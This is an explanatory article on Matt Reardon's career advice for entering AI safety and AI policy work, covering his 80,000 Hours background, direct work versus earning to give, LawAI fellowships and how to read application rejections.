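# Matt Reardon's advice on entering AI safety and AI policy careers

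## Who Matt Reardon is and what his advice rests on

Matt Reardon is an American lawyer who spent about three years as a career advisor at 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want to do good with their work. He has since run programmes at a think tank on AI law and founded an organisation that supports university groups. He has also given a lot of public advice to people who want to work on AI safety or AI policy, mostly in passing, in answer to questions. How far to trust that advice depends on what he was able to see in his work.

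### 80,000 Hours and the work it recommends

80,000 Hours is named after the rough number of hours in a career. It came out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. Besides its website, podcast and job board, it offers free one-on-one advising calls. People have to apply for these calls, and almost all of them take place over Zoom.

In September 2023 the advisors took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. In *We're the 80,000 Hours Career Advising team*, Hoskin introduced five of them. She had a doctorate in psychology and neuroscience, and her colleagues included a former machine learning engineer, a medical doctor and a philosopher who had worked in consulting. Reardon was the one to ask about law, government and policy, especially in the United States. One advisor explained in the thread that the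 calls mainly help people think through their own plans, and that outsiders wrongly expect advisors to recite 80,000 Hours' official views.

Two fields come up throughout his advice. Technical AI safety is research and engineering meant to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect when they do not. AI governance is work on the laws, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk*, last updated in September 2026, treats them as separate career paths, alongside narrower ones such as AI security and grantmaking. People can move between them, though. An advisor in the 2023 thread pointed out that someone who learns machine learning but never gets a safety research job can still become a useful advisor to policymakers.

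Reardon's own area is governance, specifically law. He once described the lawyer's role roughly as follows. Policy researchers propose that society draw lines around what AI models can do, with set consequences when a model crosses one. A lawyer then considers how someone who dislikes the proposal would interpret and challenge its wording, given the other laws in force, and rewrites it until it is likely to produce the outcome the researchers wanted.

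Reardon has admitted that he is weaker on the technical side. In a forum thread where people confessed their failings, he wrote, as Mjreard, that he tends to seek out arguments he already finds legible, meaning big-picture and social-science ones. He thought it was a bigger question whether the technical work on alignment and model evaluation makes sense, and said he had neglected it. Readers should probably give his opinion less weight when choosing between research agendas in technical safety than when choosing between law jobs.

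### From patent law to NEST

Reardon has a bachelor's degree in philosophy and economics and a law degree from Harvard, according to *Matt Reardon*, his staff page at LawAI, where he later worked. In his blog post *12 Theses on EA*, he says he became interested in effective altruism (EA) in 2014 and got involved in 2015. He ran two EA groups at Harvard, one for the law school and one for all the graduate schools. He was a patent litigator at the law firm Sidley Austin in Chicago.

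He then moved to London to join the advising team. The exact start date is not on record, but he had been there three years by early October 2024, so he joined around autumn 2021. Besides taking calls, he was, according to LawAI, a product manager responsible for the growth and quality of the advising service. His old forum profile also lists finding new advisees, reviewing applications and public speaking. Through reviewing applications, he saw something of the people who never got a call.

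Reardon announced that he was leaving 80,000 Hours on an episode of its informal podcast, which was recorded in early October 2024 but not released until April 2025. He was leaving largely because he wanted a bigger challenge. He planned to spend three months in Korea, move to the United States, and run programmes at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank that does legal research and advises governments on AI. He expected to be a sort of in-house 80,000 Hours there, working out which lawyers and law students the institute should reach, what they needed to know, and how to bring them in, partly through paid research fellowships.

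In *12 Theses on EA*, Reardon says he spent ten months at "a safety-oriented AI org" after his three years of advising. This fits LawAI and would mean he left in the second half of 2025.

In 2026 Reardon announced on the forum that he was starting a project to revive in-person EA communities and was looking for a co-founder. He and Sarah Bluhm, who had worked on university groups at the Centre for Effective Altruism, then founded the Network for EA Support & Training (NEST). Running NEST is his main work as of late 2026.

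NEST coaches the students and organisers who lead EA groups. In *Building Ideas-First EA*, Reardon planned for it to focus on seven universities from a longer list that includes Harvard, Stanford, MIT and Georgetown, and perhaps to hire full-time organisers who would each cover one or two campuses. It offers grants of up to $20,000 for a group's expenses, multi-day workshops, one-to-one advice for members and a library of about 200 articles. When a commenter asked why Oxford, Cambridge and the rest of Europe were missing from the list, he said that he and Bluhm are American and that Europe was too far away, physically and culturally, for such hands-on work. Reardon's *Opening a Soul-Saving Shop* (2026) gives a slightly looser scale of five to ten groups and three workshops.

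Although Reardon is a former career advisor, his own organisation, NEST, does not aim to place people in jobs. He calls it "ideas-first" as opposed to "careers-first". He thinks organisers should raise important questions and supply missing context, and that a particular job or programme may be honest advice for one member and wrong for another. He no longer gives career advice full time, but he still offers to lead campus sessions on AI risk, AI policy and career choice. The case for NEST now rests partly on the idea that others push people towards jobs too soon.

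### What an advisor sees

Reardon wrote in the 2023 thread that people were often surprised that a full-time advisor does only about 400 calls a year. They imagined something like five a day, or 1,300 a year. He roughly estimated that each advisee takes 2.25 hours of focused time, covering preparation, the call, notes and research on new questions afterwards, arranging introductions, and follow-up emails.

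At 2.25 hours each, 400 advisees take 900 hours, or half of a working year of 45 forty-hour weeks. Five calls a day at that rate would require more than eleven hours of focused work. The other half of the year goes to following the news and the job markets the team tracks, learning enough about many fields to be a useful generalist, marketing, assessing the service's impact, and maintaining the internal systems that keep the time per advisee from growing.

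The load may have eased since. 80,000 Hours reported in its *Half-year update* for the second half of 2025 that four advisors were aiming for roughly 300 calls in the following quarter. If that is the team's total, each advisor would take about 75 calls a quarter, or 300 a year.

At his rate, Reardon would have advised at most 1,200 people in three years, since he also had marketing and product work to do. Even half that number would be far more career conversations than almost anyone in the field has had. They gave him a good view of how people reason before they act, including which options they consider, where they get stuck, and what they cannot explain when asked. His knowledge of hiring was less direct. He wrote that the advisors "obviously aren't the hiring orgs" but had reasonable expectations about how those organisations would judge an applicant's experience, because they had been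 through such hiring rounds and had talked to many people on both sides.

The people Reardon advised on these calls were not a representative sample, though he set a low bar for applying. He thought the ten-minute application was worthwhile for anyone who had read or listened to some 80,000 Hours material, found it interesting, and was truly unsure about their long-run career. Applicants did not have to identify with effective altruism, but they did need to want to do good and care about how much they did. They also did not strictly have to be open to working on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), though this was the team's top priority and the area it knew best.

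Even so, these were people who had found 80,000 Hours, liked it, and applied, and the team then chose among them. Reardon would have seen few people who entered AI policy through a congressional office without ever hearing of effective altruism, or who never doubted what they wanted to do. Selection seems stricter now. In *Free, personalised, and impact-focused career advising*, 80,000 Hours says it is most helpful to people who are open to the possibility of rapid AI progress in the near future and who hope to work on one of its pressing problems, AI risk above all. A reader who meets Reardon's two conditions may therefore still be turned down.

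He advised people during both a boom and a slump in EA funding, and advice about how boldly to act depends a good deal on how much money is available. In his 2026 announcement he looked back at 2022, his first year of advising, when money for EA projects was plentiful and someone with a plausible idea could expect funding. He regretted how slow he had been to see this, and said he had "allowed people a lot of excuses". The crypto exchange FTX, whose founder was behind much of that money, collapsed at the end of 2022.

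### Whether the calls worked

The team has feedback figures for its advising. In the 2023 thread, a questioner mentioned a meme that the calls were a waste of time and just told everyone to go into AI safety. An advisor, apparently not Reardon, replied with scores from their own advisees on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant "somewhat useful" and 7 meant "really useful". 97% gave at least a 4, and 75% gave a 6 or a 7. On its current advising page, 80,000 Hours reports that 95% of the thousands of people it has advised would recommend the service to a friend, and that 76% said they had changed their career plans to something of higher impact.

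These numbers are decent evidence that people find the calls pleasant and clarifying, which refutes the first half of the meme, but much weaker evidence that the advice is right. The 76% is based on advisees' own judgement about their plans, which can change back. It doesn't show whether they got the job, whether they would have gone for it anyway, or whether it did more good than their old one. Satisfaction scores can't measure a call's counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. The figures also don't separate Reardon's calls from his colleagues'.

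The team could not refute the other half of the meme with data. The same advisor did not think anyone tracked what share of advisees the team thought should go into AI safety, and said that advisors discuss other interests with people who are not excited by AI work or do not seem suited to it.

Arden Koehler, who ran the 80,000 Hours website, wrote in the thread Hoskin led that effects on people's careers are hard to find out about, often take years and are sometimes difficult to evaluate, so the organisation gets weaker feedback than it would like. An advisor who stays three years will leave before many of the careers he discussed have developed far. Reardon's claims about what people get wrong in a conversation are therefore better supported than his claims about what works out a decade later, which rest mostly on general principles and a few cases he knows well.

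### His view of the turn towards AI

For most of its history, 80,000 Hours compared problems as well as careers. Comparing problems by how much good an extra person's work on each would do is called cause prioritisation, and Reardon regards it as close to the core of effective altruism. In 2025 the organisation narrowed its main focus to helping the world safely through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. When it announced the change, it conceded that it was "taking a bet" that might fail, and argued that doing the most good requires such bets.

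Reardon had already left, and he objected in *The soul of EA is in trouble* (2025), writing that his old employer was "effectively saying the analysis is done". He argued that getting people to work on AI safety is a different aim from getting them to do the most good. Someone driven to work on animal welfare, for example, might do more good there. The case for AI might also contain a mistake, and an organisation that has stopped examining the question is less likely to find it. He added that "AI safety" covers everything from preventing human extinction to preventing petty scams, so people who join without the underlying reasons may drift towards the less important work. He did not think things had reached a crisis.

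Koehler replied that people and organisations trying to do good have always had to pick an intermediate outcome to aim at. That seems right, but it doesn't fully address Reardon's worry about what happens to people who join after the outcome has been picked and never see how it was chosen.

He later took a milder line. In a forum comment, he agreed that effective altruism had lost something, but said 80,000 Hours had a strong argument that the world had gained enough to make up for it, because the people it draws into AI safety and related work may matter more than the people its unusual priorities put off. He had talked to the staff about this and said they had made the decision consciously. In *Opening a Soul-Saving Shop*, he allows that the narrowing "may be right" but maintains that it has left a gap, which NEST exists to fill.

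Reardon did all his advising before the change, at a service that put AI first but still advised people on biosecurity, community building and other paths. Much of his advice about choosing and moving between jobs is therefore general, and he applied it to AI because so many of the openings and applicants were there.

### Where the advice survives

His most direct statements are comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, usually a paragraph or two answering one person's question. The 2023 thread is the richest single source, but several advisors answered there, often under the same question, so only the answers that also appear on Reardon's comment page can safely be attributed to him. He ran 80,000 Hours' informal podcast series for a time and later started *Expected Volume*, a show of unscripted conversations, with Chana Messinger, the organisation's head of video. He speaks more loosely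 on podcasts and tends to overstate a point, then qualify it when a colleague objects, so the qualified version is usually more reliable. His blog posts are more developed and more combative, and they concern the state of the movement more than individual career choices. He has also given career talks at EA conferences.

Reardon is not Matt Beard, another 80,000 Hours advisor, who wrote "Your goal isn't really to get a job" and a guide to entering AI safety in three months.

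## Settling an aim and choosing a route

In the September 2023 thread, someone asked the advisors which advice they gave most often and most widely. Reardon gave two answers, each about a mistake he kept seeing on calls.

### What the plan is for

Reardon's first answer, which he thought might surprise people, was to take cause prioritisation seriously, or more generally to be clear about your ultimate goals. When people tell him they want to do X, he asks why. Their reason usually doesn't connect to anything they ultimately care about, so he asks why that reason matters, and they "more or less draw a blank". He granted that it is a big question. Another advisor in Hoskin's thread similarly wrote that most people have never asked themselves how they define positive impact.

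A hypothetical advisee, Dana, is in her third year as a litigator at a law firm and wants to move to an AI policy think tank in Washington. She says legislators are writing the rules on AI now and she wants to help shape them, but she can't explain why she wants to. She may fear that people will lose control of advanced AI, in which case a group that drafts rules for the most capable models would suit her far better than one that works on copyright. She may mostly be angry at landlords and employers who use software to turn people away, in which case a state attorney general's office could suit her better than any think tank. Or she may just be tired of litigation, which is a fair reason to leave a law firm but doesn't explain why she should choose AI.

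The second "why" also lets Dana judge her decision later. Reardon described clarity about goals partly as knowing how you will tell, afterward, whether you decided well. Getting an offer counts as success if Dana only wanted a job in AI policy, but if she wanted to make a catastrophe less likely, she has to ask two years later whether any rule is different because of her.

Going blank on a call is only weak evidence that someone's plan is bad, because some people who choose well have trouble explaining their choices, especially to a stranger on Zoom. But someone who never finds an answer will struggle to judge whether an open AI job is a good one.

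The answer can depend on facts as well as values. In *12 Theses on EA*, Reardon considers a strong form of technological determinism, in which the easiest kinds of AI to build will dominate whatever anyone does. If that were true, the best an altruist could do would be to pass spare resources to people who need them more. One reader found this fatalistic, since people still try to live longer, healthier lives even though everyone dies. The think tank would make sense for Dana only if she rejected this strong form.

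### The pull of instant impact

Reardon's second answer was "Don't be too fixated on instant impact." He thought people often choose whatever sounds good or ambitious for current problems, even when they are not the best people to tackle them, and that they "might burn a lot of future opportunities by doing so". He added that they should still take good opportunities as they come, and that the details vary from person to person.

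He didn't say how someone might burn opportunities, but Dana, for example, could quit before she has learned much law, spend her savings on six months of unpaid research, and do it badly in a field small enough for her next employer to hear about it. One of his colleagues wrote in the thread that people often have to spend some time building skills, without much impact, before they switch.

How well this advice has aged depends on how soon very powerful AI arrives. Koehler noted in the same thread that confidence in a short timeline would be a reason for 80,000 Hours to favour older audiences, presumably because they need less preparation. Someone who expects the next three years to be decisive has little use for a five-year plan to build skills. Even then, Reardon's point about fit holds, since starting an urgent job early doesn't help much if the person is bad at it.

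### Levelling up

A year later, in the farewell episode from 80,000 Hours, Reardon said that much of why he was leaving "rhymes with" the advice he gave most often, which he called levelling up. This means taking on a bigger challenge, doing it really well, and making the result so clear to outsiders that they trust you with more.

Reardon argued that the people who worry most about AI are a small group asking society for large changes, and that they need credibility with policymakers, funders and possible collaborators before society will let them have much say. They get it by building things that other people can see are good. He mentioned SB 1047, a California bill that the governor had just vetoed. As Reardon read it, the bill made clear that developers of new AI models would be liable for the harm those models caused. He hoped such vetoes would stop once the people behind these bills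 were credible and accomplished enough. He gave no evidence that a lack of credibility sank this one, and governors veto bills for many other reasons.

Koehler interrupted to say that people can also just do useful things, because she didn't want listeners to think this was a pyramid scheme. Reardon agreed. He thinks of himself as "a very meta person", meaning he is drawn to work that brings in more people and money, and he had framed his advice that way.

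Reardon also advises people seeking credibility to be open about their ties to effective altruism (EA). Writing on the forum as Mjreard, he said that "the best optics are honesty, earnestness, and candor", and that someone who has left the movement should at least admit to having been in it. He claimed that nobody cares about EA except its members and some bad-faith critics, but later admitted he had overstated this and guessed that perhaps 20% of people in tech have heard of it. A political office may track such ties more closely than a software company does, so candour could hurt an applicant there, though probably less than an evasion that anyone can check online.

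Reardon's own reasons for leaving were more personal than the theory suggests. He told his colleagues that he had stopped levelling up, and mostly blamed himself. Early on he had mishandled his relationship with his manager, Michelle Hutchinson, by dwelling on a disagreement about vision instead of looking for work they could do well together. Huon Porteous, who had joined a year after him, now seemed to be on a leadership track, and Reardon did not. He believed he had learned from the mistake but still felt weighed down by it, so he wanted a fresh start where he could apply the lesson, as well as a bigger challenge. Anyone who wants to level up might ask which of the two they are after, since a fresh start doesn't require a harder job.

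### Direct work and the GiveWell example

Reardon's advisees often asked whether to do direct work, meaning a job that itself works on the problem, or earn to give, meaning take a well-paid job to donate much of the income. He said in the episode that direct work "kind of strictly dominates" for someone really ambitious and serious. He argued that if you build a project or organisation well enough, people with far more money than you could ever earn will notice and fund it.

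Reardon's example was GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends the ones that do the most good per dollar. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded it after working at the hedge fund Bridgewater. As he tells it, GiveWell gave the best advice on the most important question, and a very rich couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, recognised this. They wanted GiveWell to allocate their money more strategically and with a longer view, and this work grew into Open Philanthropy, the large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky and Hassenfeld could have stayed at Bridgewater and risen nearly to the top, he said, and still not have done "a meaningful fraction" of what Open Philanthropy can do.

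He is surely right about the relative sizes. But this is one case, and he chose it because it worked. We are less likely to hear about people who built something excellent that no billionaire noticed. Moskovitz and Tuna might also have given much of the money away without GiveWell, in which case its founders deserve credit for improving where the money went but not for the whole sum. In *12 Theses on EA*, Reardon calls his account "maybe-naïve" and says he isn't sure how far attracting billionaires was part of GiveWell's model. If it wasn't, GiveWell is a poor guide for someone who sets out to attract one. He still thinks the world needs another GiveWell, perhaps one that advises donors on political campaigns.

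"Strictly dominates" is also too strong, even with "kind of" in front of it. In decision theory, one option strictly dominates another if it turns out better whatever happens, and a failed project doesn't turn out better than a donated salary. Reardon's argument is really about expected value. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lawyer could either donate $50,000 a year or start a project with some chance of attracting $10 million a year that would otherwise have done no good. Ignoring anything the project achieves on a small scale, it beats donating if its chance of success is above 1 in 200. If it could only attract $1 million a year, the chance would have to be above 1 in 20, and nobody can work out the actual chance from GiveWell's history.

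### The case for earning to give

On the forum, Mjreard seems to hold the opposite view. He called earning to give "the correct primary route to impact for the majority of current EAs". He was objecting to a project built on solemn pledges, which he feared would make direct work even more prestigious.

Reardon argued that too much praise for direct work makes people who can't get it feel unvalued and drift away from the movement. Others broaden their idea of an impactful organisation to include their own employer, when they could do more good by taking a conventional job and donating to the very best organisations. He also thought money was scarcer than it looked, because effective altruists have committed only a tiny amount relative to the world's problems. It takes "really incredible talent" to do more good by using that money than by adding to it.

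Others held similar views. In *Debate*, a forum discussion of whether enough effective altruists earn to give, one commenter said they were speaking up only because nobody else had disagreed with the view that too few do. The commenter could not think of many people in direct work who ought to switch. This is compatible with Reardon's view, because most people who already have direct jobs have come through a hard selection process, and he was talking about the majority who haven't.

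The discussion's reading list includes a useful question from Yonatan Cale, who asks employers how much a successful applicant would have to earn before the employer would prefer their donations to their work. Reardon once gave figures that allow a rough answer. While defending a referral scheme for the advising service, he wrote that hiring managers quite often call their first choice 25% better than their second. For a job that pays $100,000, his naive estimate of the difference was $25,000 a year, but he thought it might really be about $50,000 because top organisations often pay people much less than a grantmaker would give up to have them there. On the higher estimate, a first-choice candidate who could donate more than $50,000 a year to the same organisation should probably turn the job down and donate. This calculation leaves out whatever the runner-up would do instead, and it doesn't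 hold when the first choice is far better than everyone else.

### Two pieces of advice for different people

In the 80,000 Hours episode, Koehler asked Reardon whether he would give the direct-work advice to anyone talented, altruistic and thoughtful enough. "It's quite a high bar," he answered, and he wasn't sure he cleared it himself. He would give the advice to "the aspirational version" of himself. So the two statements apply to different people. Most should earn to give, while a few should try to build something that others will fund.

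An older comment by Mjreard, from his years as an advisor, contains both ideas. In it, he wrote that earning to give "can strictly dominate some other options". He estimated that a lawyer four or five years into a job at a large firm could pay for two public defenders with 25 to 30% of their salary. But he added that there are better options, such as founding something, that are harder to find and evaluate. He thought people who want to do good tend to be modest and see themselves as line workers, so there may be a shortage of people willing to build and sell new solutions. In both cases, the choice depends on whether money can buy a good replacement, so someone who can pay for two people as good as herself should donate, while someone whose work no salary could buy should do the work.

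Most jobs in AI safety and policy lie somewhere between public defender and founder of GiveWell, and Reardon is less definite about them. He said people need to be "well calibrated and thoughtful" about whether to pursue a particular direct-work opportunity, and for how long. The question of how long suggests that someone in Dana's position should decide in advance when to stop applying and go back to earning. Reardon himself went from a law firm into direct work. He puts his total donations to EA causes at $45,000, which he admits is less than 10% of his income.

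### Knowing whether you clear the bar

His answer to this was to use your track record. He called his own "mixed" as a predictor of whether he would succeed at something bigger, and said he should therefore aim for the high upside, despite a lot of risk that it wouldn't work out.

This is the weakest step in his advice. A strong record is presumably also a reason to try. If strong and mixed records both lead to the same choice, the test rules out only people with a poor record, so the bar isn't high. His reasoning works better as advice for people who could recover from failure. The bad outcome he pictured for himself was wishing he had "kept humming along", giving solid advice to good people. Dana, who has student loans and few contacts in the field, could lose much more, and a bold move may be exactly the kind that closes off her later opportunities.

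Koehler also asked whether everyone should always be trying to level up. Reardon said no, because it depends on comparative advantage, meaning where a person is most useful given what everyone else working on the problem can do. He called it an "easy cop out" for everyone to aim as high as possible and let employers sort them, because he didn't trust employers to do it well. LawAI had just ranked him above its other candidates, and he could think of many ways it might have got that wrong. Once hired, he said, people who are solid but not the best fit tend to stay, because colleagues like them and a nonprofit has no profit figure to expose the problem. Koehler wasn't convinced that people stay put too much, given how often they change roles in EA and the burden that places on employers.

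Reardon put the odds more starkly in *12 Theses on EA*. Some openings attract 300 applicants per role, and he says there are unlimited jobs "but only for exceptional candidates", which he calls a truth people find hard to say. He wants field builders (the people who run fellowships, student groups and advising services) to tell newcomers this early, and to admit that they don't know a newcomer well enough to predict whether that person is exceptional.

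Several readers objected. One, who works in a demanding part of cooperative AI, finds that only one in ten or twenty people with a suitable background really understands it, and can't predict which ones will. This reader therefore gives time to anyone who wants to try, and prefers to tell people that it is very hard but that steady effort might get them there. Another said that nobody agrees on what "exceptional" means, that employers avoid risky hires, and that the skills in fashion change. Someone who didn't fit when the field wanted interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside models, might have done well once it wanted people to test what models can do.

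These objections seem right, and Reardon's own admission that field builders can't predict who will succeed supports them. His warning about the odds still holds, but a rejection is mostly evidence about one role at one time and doesn't prove that an applicant is unexceptional.

### Contributing without a job in the field

When someone on the forum described the bar for helping with AI risk as high, Mjreard replied, "The bar for contributing is low." He thought people often confuse it with the bar for getting hired, which is high. He wrote that anyone who believes AI risk is the most important problem should try to contribute more than they do now, whether or not they are ever paid for it.

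He gave no examples, but Dana could stay at her firm, donate, and send comments on a draft state bill. A software engineer could spend evenings trying to reproduce a published safety result. An advisor in Hoskin's thread said that if Shakira asked whether to give up singing for machine learning, they would tell her to stay an artist and use her platform to spread important messages. Unpaid work takes spare time and often money, which not everyone has. For those who can manage it, it also helps with the track-record problem. Dana, for example, would find out whether she is good at AI policy before giving up her salary.

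Reardon thinks people should specialise rather than try to contribute in every way at once. He told a forum user who was good at explaining EA ideas not to worry about personal diet or donations if doing so interfered with that work, because the big gains come from specialising. He made an exception for the very wealthy.

In *12 Theses on EA*, Reardon compares the movement to professional sport. EA organisations present themselves as recruiting players (direct workers), but he thinks they should recruit fans (donors). Fans want the team to win without asking what is in it for them, and some of them later become players. He recalls that when he first came across EA, people mainly discussed earning to give and where to donate, everyone felt on an equal footing, and many later leaders came from that group. This is one person's memory of a much smaller movement, and he concedes that the real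 story is more complicated. Still, the comparison makes donating a respectable route in its own right, not just a fallback for people who failed to get a job.

Reardon doesn't expect fans or players to give everything. He describes EA as deliberately limited, so that its members keep a large share of their time and money for themselves. He wishes talented people who lose months to self-reproach would grow an ego and do good "only when they saw fit", and he suspects they would do more good that way. One reader objected to the limit, replying that some people do live far more selflessly and that others come close through their own efforts.

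## Building skills and applying to programmes and jobs

Reardon's advice for people who want a job in the field is most useful on legal work, because he trained in it and later recruited for it. His former colleagues are better guides to technical work.

### What a lawyer adds to an AI policy

Reardon describes the lawyer's job as rewording a policy until it survives a hostile reading. As an invented example, suppose a draft bill makes an AI developer liable for harm that "its model" causes. The company's lawyer will argue that once a stranger has downloaded the model and retrained it, it is no longer the company's model. The drafter can add "including modified versions", but then the company might owe damages for something a stranger had rebuilt almost from scratch. So the drafter has to draw a line between small changes and large ones, and check it against existing law on defective products.

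In the farewell episode from 80,000 Hours, Reardon discussed California's SB 1047. He thought the bill mostly restated a principle that judges developed centuries ago, that people who cause harm should compensate the victim. Opponents used the same point to argue that the bill was unnecessary, but Reardon thought the law was less settled than that. Section 230, a US statute, shields online platforms from much of the liability for what their users post, and he said many people in tech assume that AI companies have similar protection. He admitted that he didn't know the statute's details and was describing an attitude in the industry.

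Cases are hard when the developer is several steps away from the harm. A company might release a model openly, someone else might retrain it, and it might change hands four times before anyone misused it. A court would have to decide whether the company was still responsible. Reardon worried that judges, who see themselves as carrying out the legislature's intentions, would take the bill's failure as a sign that liability requires a close causal link between the developer and the harm. Koehler asked whether developers might now face less liability than if nobody had proposed the bill, and Reardon said yes.

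He expected the companies' lawyers to bring this up in court, but he didn't expect it to carry much weight. Even that may be too pessimistic, because California's legislature passed the bill and the governor stopped it. A judge looking for the legislature's intentions could just as easily conclude that it wanted developers to be liable. Reardon also hoped for a new bill, which he said could fix the problem.

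Koehler also asked Reardon why he wanted another law on top of the existing ones, since conservatives tend to dislike that. Reardon, who calls himself the most conservative member of 80,000 Hours, was sympathetic, because a law meant to clarify an older one usually leaves the older one in force, and an agency that wants more staff can then enforce both. He made an exception for AI because he thought people might be unable to control it and the results could be catastrophic. The bill's threshold was $500 million in damage, which he said most people found too low, since they were worried about many billions or trillions.

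People mostly learn this kind of reading by practising law, and they can lose it. By late 2024 Reardon had been away from the law for more than three years and felt rusty. He expected to have to relearn the vocabulary, the recent developments and the profession's status games. But lawyers respect work on almost any kind of law, and he thought a patent litigator could talk happily to an immigration lawyer about either one's cases. So Dana, the hypothetical litigator who wants to move to a think tank, needn't regard her years at the firm as wasted, because a litigator's job involves attacking other people's wording.

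### LawAI's fellowships

When Reardon joined LawAI, he planned to pay summer, winter and annual fellows to do research there, and hoped the institute could later hire some of them full time. He expected most to be lawyers or law students, with perhaps a few academics from neighbouring fields. The fellowships would let the fellows and the institute try each other out, which is valuable if hiring rounds predict performance as poorly as he thought.

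Much of this plan now exists. LawAI's *Winter Research Fellowship (US Law & Policy)* advertised the first winter round in 2025, at $1,500 a week. LawAI's *2026 Summer Research Fellowship* offered ten weeks of full-time work at $1,500 to $2,400 a week, and LawAI's *Seasonal Fellowships* lists both winter and summer fellows for 2026. The institute is now taking applications for summer 2027, on these terms:

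| Track | Place | Weekly pay | Relocation payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Washington, DC, in person if possible | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| EU Law | Cambridge, UK, in person if possible | £1,000 | £7,000 |
| Legal Frontiers | Mainly remote | $1,800 in the US, £1,000 in the UK or EU | In some cases |

Applicants don't need experience with AI. For the US track, LawAI asks for formal study of US law or comparable professional experience, and someone about to start law school can qualify. Legal Frontiers covers newer questions, such as how to build AI systems that follow the law. It accepts a few people from fields like economics or computer science if they can explain how their research would shape law or policy. LawAI expects anyone doing technical research to find their own technical supervisor.

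Selection is quick by the standards of the field. The form takes about 20 minutes, a recorded interview takes another 20, and the final interview lasts up to 45, so Dana could complete the whole process in under an hour and a half. The fellowship itself is full time from 14 June to 20 August, and she would need to take long leave or resign from her job to do it.

According to LawAI, earlier summer fellows went on to the US Department of Commerce, the European AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute, AI companies, universities and LawAI itself. The fellowship can therefore lead to serious jobs, but LawAI doesn't say what proportion of fellows got them, and some might have done so without the fellowship.

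LawAI offers two other routes into the field. LawAI's *[Closed] Summer Institute on Law and AI 2026* describes a gathering of about 90 US lawyers, students and academics in Virginia in July, with eligible travel costs covered. Dana would need only a few days of holiday to attend, and she could give a short talk on an idea and get feedback from specialists. LawAI's *Law & AI Academic Fellowship*, whose first application round closed at the end of July 2026, is for people who want to become law professors in the United States. It is an alternative to the temporary university posts in which they usually prepare for the academic job market.

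### The technical route

Reardon doesn't seem to have given any public advice on building technical skills or on how early to apply for fellowships. Georgia Tech's *AI and the Law With Matt Reardon* (2025) advertised a November talk on export controls with a long question session on tech policy careers, but no transcript seems to be public. The advice below therefore comes from his colleagues and dates from 2023.

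Someone starting out would normally read recent papers, try to reproduce a few results, and apply for jobs and fellowships to see how employers respond. The advisors in Hoskin's thread mainly discussed what to do when nobody makes an offer. One wrote that jobs at research labs had become very competitive, and that people aiming for them might do a PhD or build their skills in industry. In another answer, an advisor called ordinary academic and software engineering routes the team's "top recommendations anyway", ahead of fellowships run by effective altruists. Safety research had too few experienced people to mentor newcomers, and the advisor thought this was much less of a problem for those who came in through a university or a software company.

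The advisors also liked these routes because they are useful even to people who never get a safety job. A machine learning engineer could move into information security, or earn to give at a company that isn't actively harmful. One advisor said that working as an engineer first would improve someone's chances and provide "a very solid plan B", but warned that many safety roles are hard to get even with experience.

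The backup plan is probably less reliable now that AI does much of the programming companies used to give junior engineers. A PhD has drawbacks too. In Transformer's 2025 article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the AI professor David Krueger says many researchers feel they have to be in industry to work on the best models. According to the article, the average computer science PhD stipend is roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Universities also have plenty of applicants, as safety has become a popular subject among students.

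The general advice to take a job or degree that would be worth having even without a later move into safety still seems right for undistinguished and strong candidates alike. Whether to choose a job or a degree depends more on the person. An engineer who can already build things but has never designed an experiment would probably gain more from a good research group than from another year of writing software, while a new graduate with several papers and no experience of large codebases might need the year of software work instead.

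### How much ten rejections prove

One of Reardon's colleagues often told advisees not to conclude much from a couple of rejections. As a rule of thumb, the advisor suggested building skills in industry after ten applications had failed without an interview, and said many of the community's most productive members had built skills there. The advisor called the number "somewhat arbitrary" and gave no calculation for it, but a simple calculation shows why two rejections are too few.

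Suppose an applicant has a 25% chance of an interview each time, and that each employer's decision is independent of the others. The chance of two straight rejections is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, so this happens to most such applicants. The chance of ten is 0.75 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 6%. The results change a good deal for weaker candidates and harder competitions:

| Chance of an interview each time | Two straight rejections | Ten straight rejections |
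|---|---|---|
| 25% | 56% | 6% |
| 10% | 81% | 35% |
| 5% | 90% | 60% |

If Dana thinks her chance is equally likely to be 25% or 10%, two rejections should barely change her mind, since they raise the probability of the lower figure from 50% to 59%. Ten rejections raise it to 86%, which would give her good reason to think her application was weak for the jobs she was choosing, but she still wouldn't know why.

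It is generous to assume that the rejections are independent, because ten employers may all reject the same muddled CV, or they may all have stopped hiring in the same month. A hiring freeze isn't evidence about Dana, and she can fix a muddled CV in a weekend, so she should ask someone who hires in the field to read her application long before the tenth rejection. The rule also works badly for the most competitive programmes. If the chance of an interview is 5%, about 56 straight rejections are as surprising as ten are at 25%.

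### Competition and timing

Many programmes are now that competitive. MATS, which pairs people early in their careers with mentors in AI safety research, had roughly 20 times as many applications in 2025 as three years before, according to Transformer, and its admission rate was nearly as low as Harvard's, which is about 4% for undergraduates. If a programme admits 4% of applicants and interviews three people for every place, the average applicant has a 12% chance of an interview, and about a 28% chance of getting no interviews from ten such applications.

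Competition was already stiff in 2023. A questioner in Hoskin's thread had applied to at least five fellowships with between 6 and 31 applicants per place. The advisor who replied said there were "a ton of opportunities" in AI governance. That may have been true then, but people should check whether it still is before relying on it. LawAI says it gets too many applications to give individual feedback.

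Deadlines also come earlier than many students expect. LawAI's applications for summer 2027 close on 29 January, about four and a half months before the fellowship starts, and LawAI says its previous EU round closed on 30 January 2026. A student who starts looking in April of her final year will have missed the deadline. LawAI aims to decide on the US track by mid-March. A law firm may want an answer before then, but applicants can ask on the form for a decision by a particular date.

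A graduate should therefore apply to several programmes in the winter before she finishes, and also accept an ordinary job or degree place, preferably one that teaches something the field needs. At these admission rates, turning down a good engineering job in the hope of a fellowship is a poor bet. If the programmes reject her, she can apply again the following year with more experience.

### Whether to stop applying

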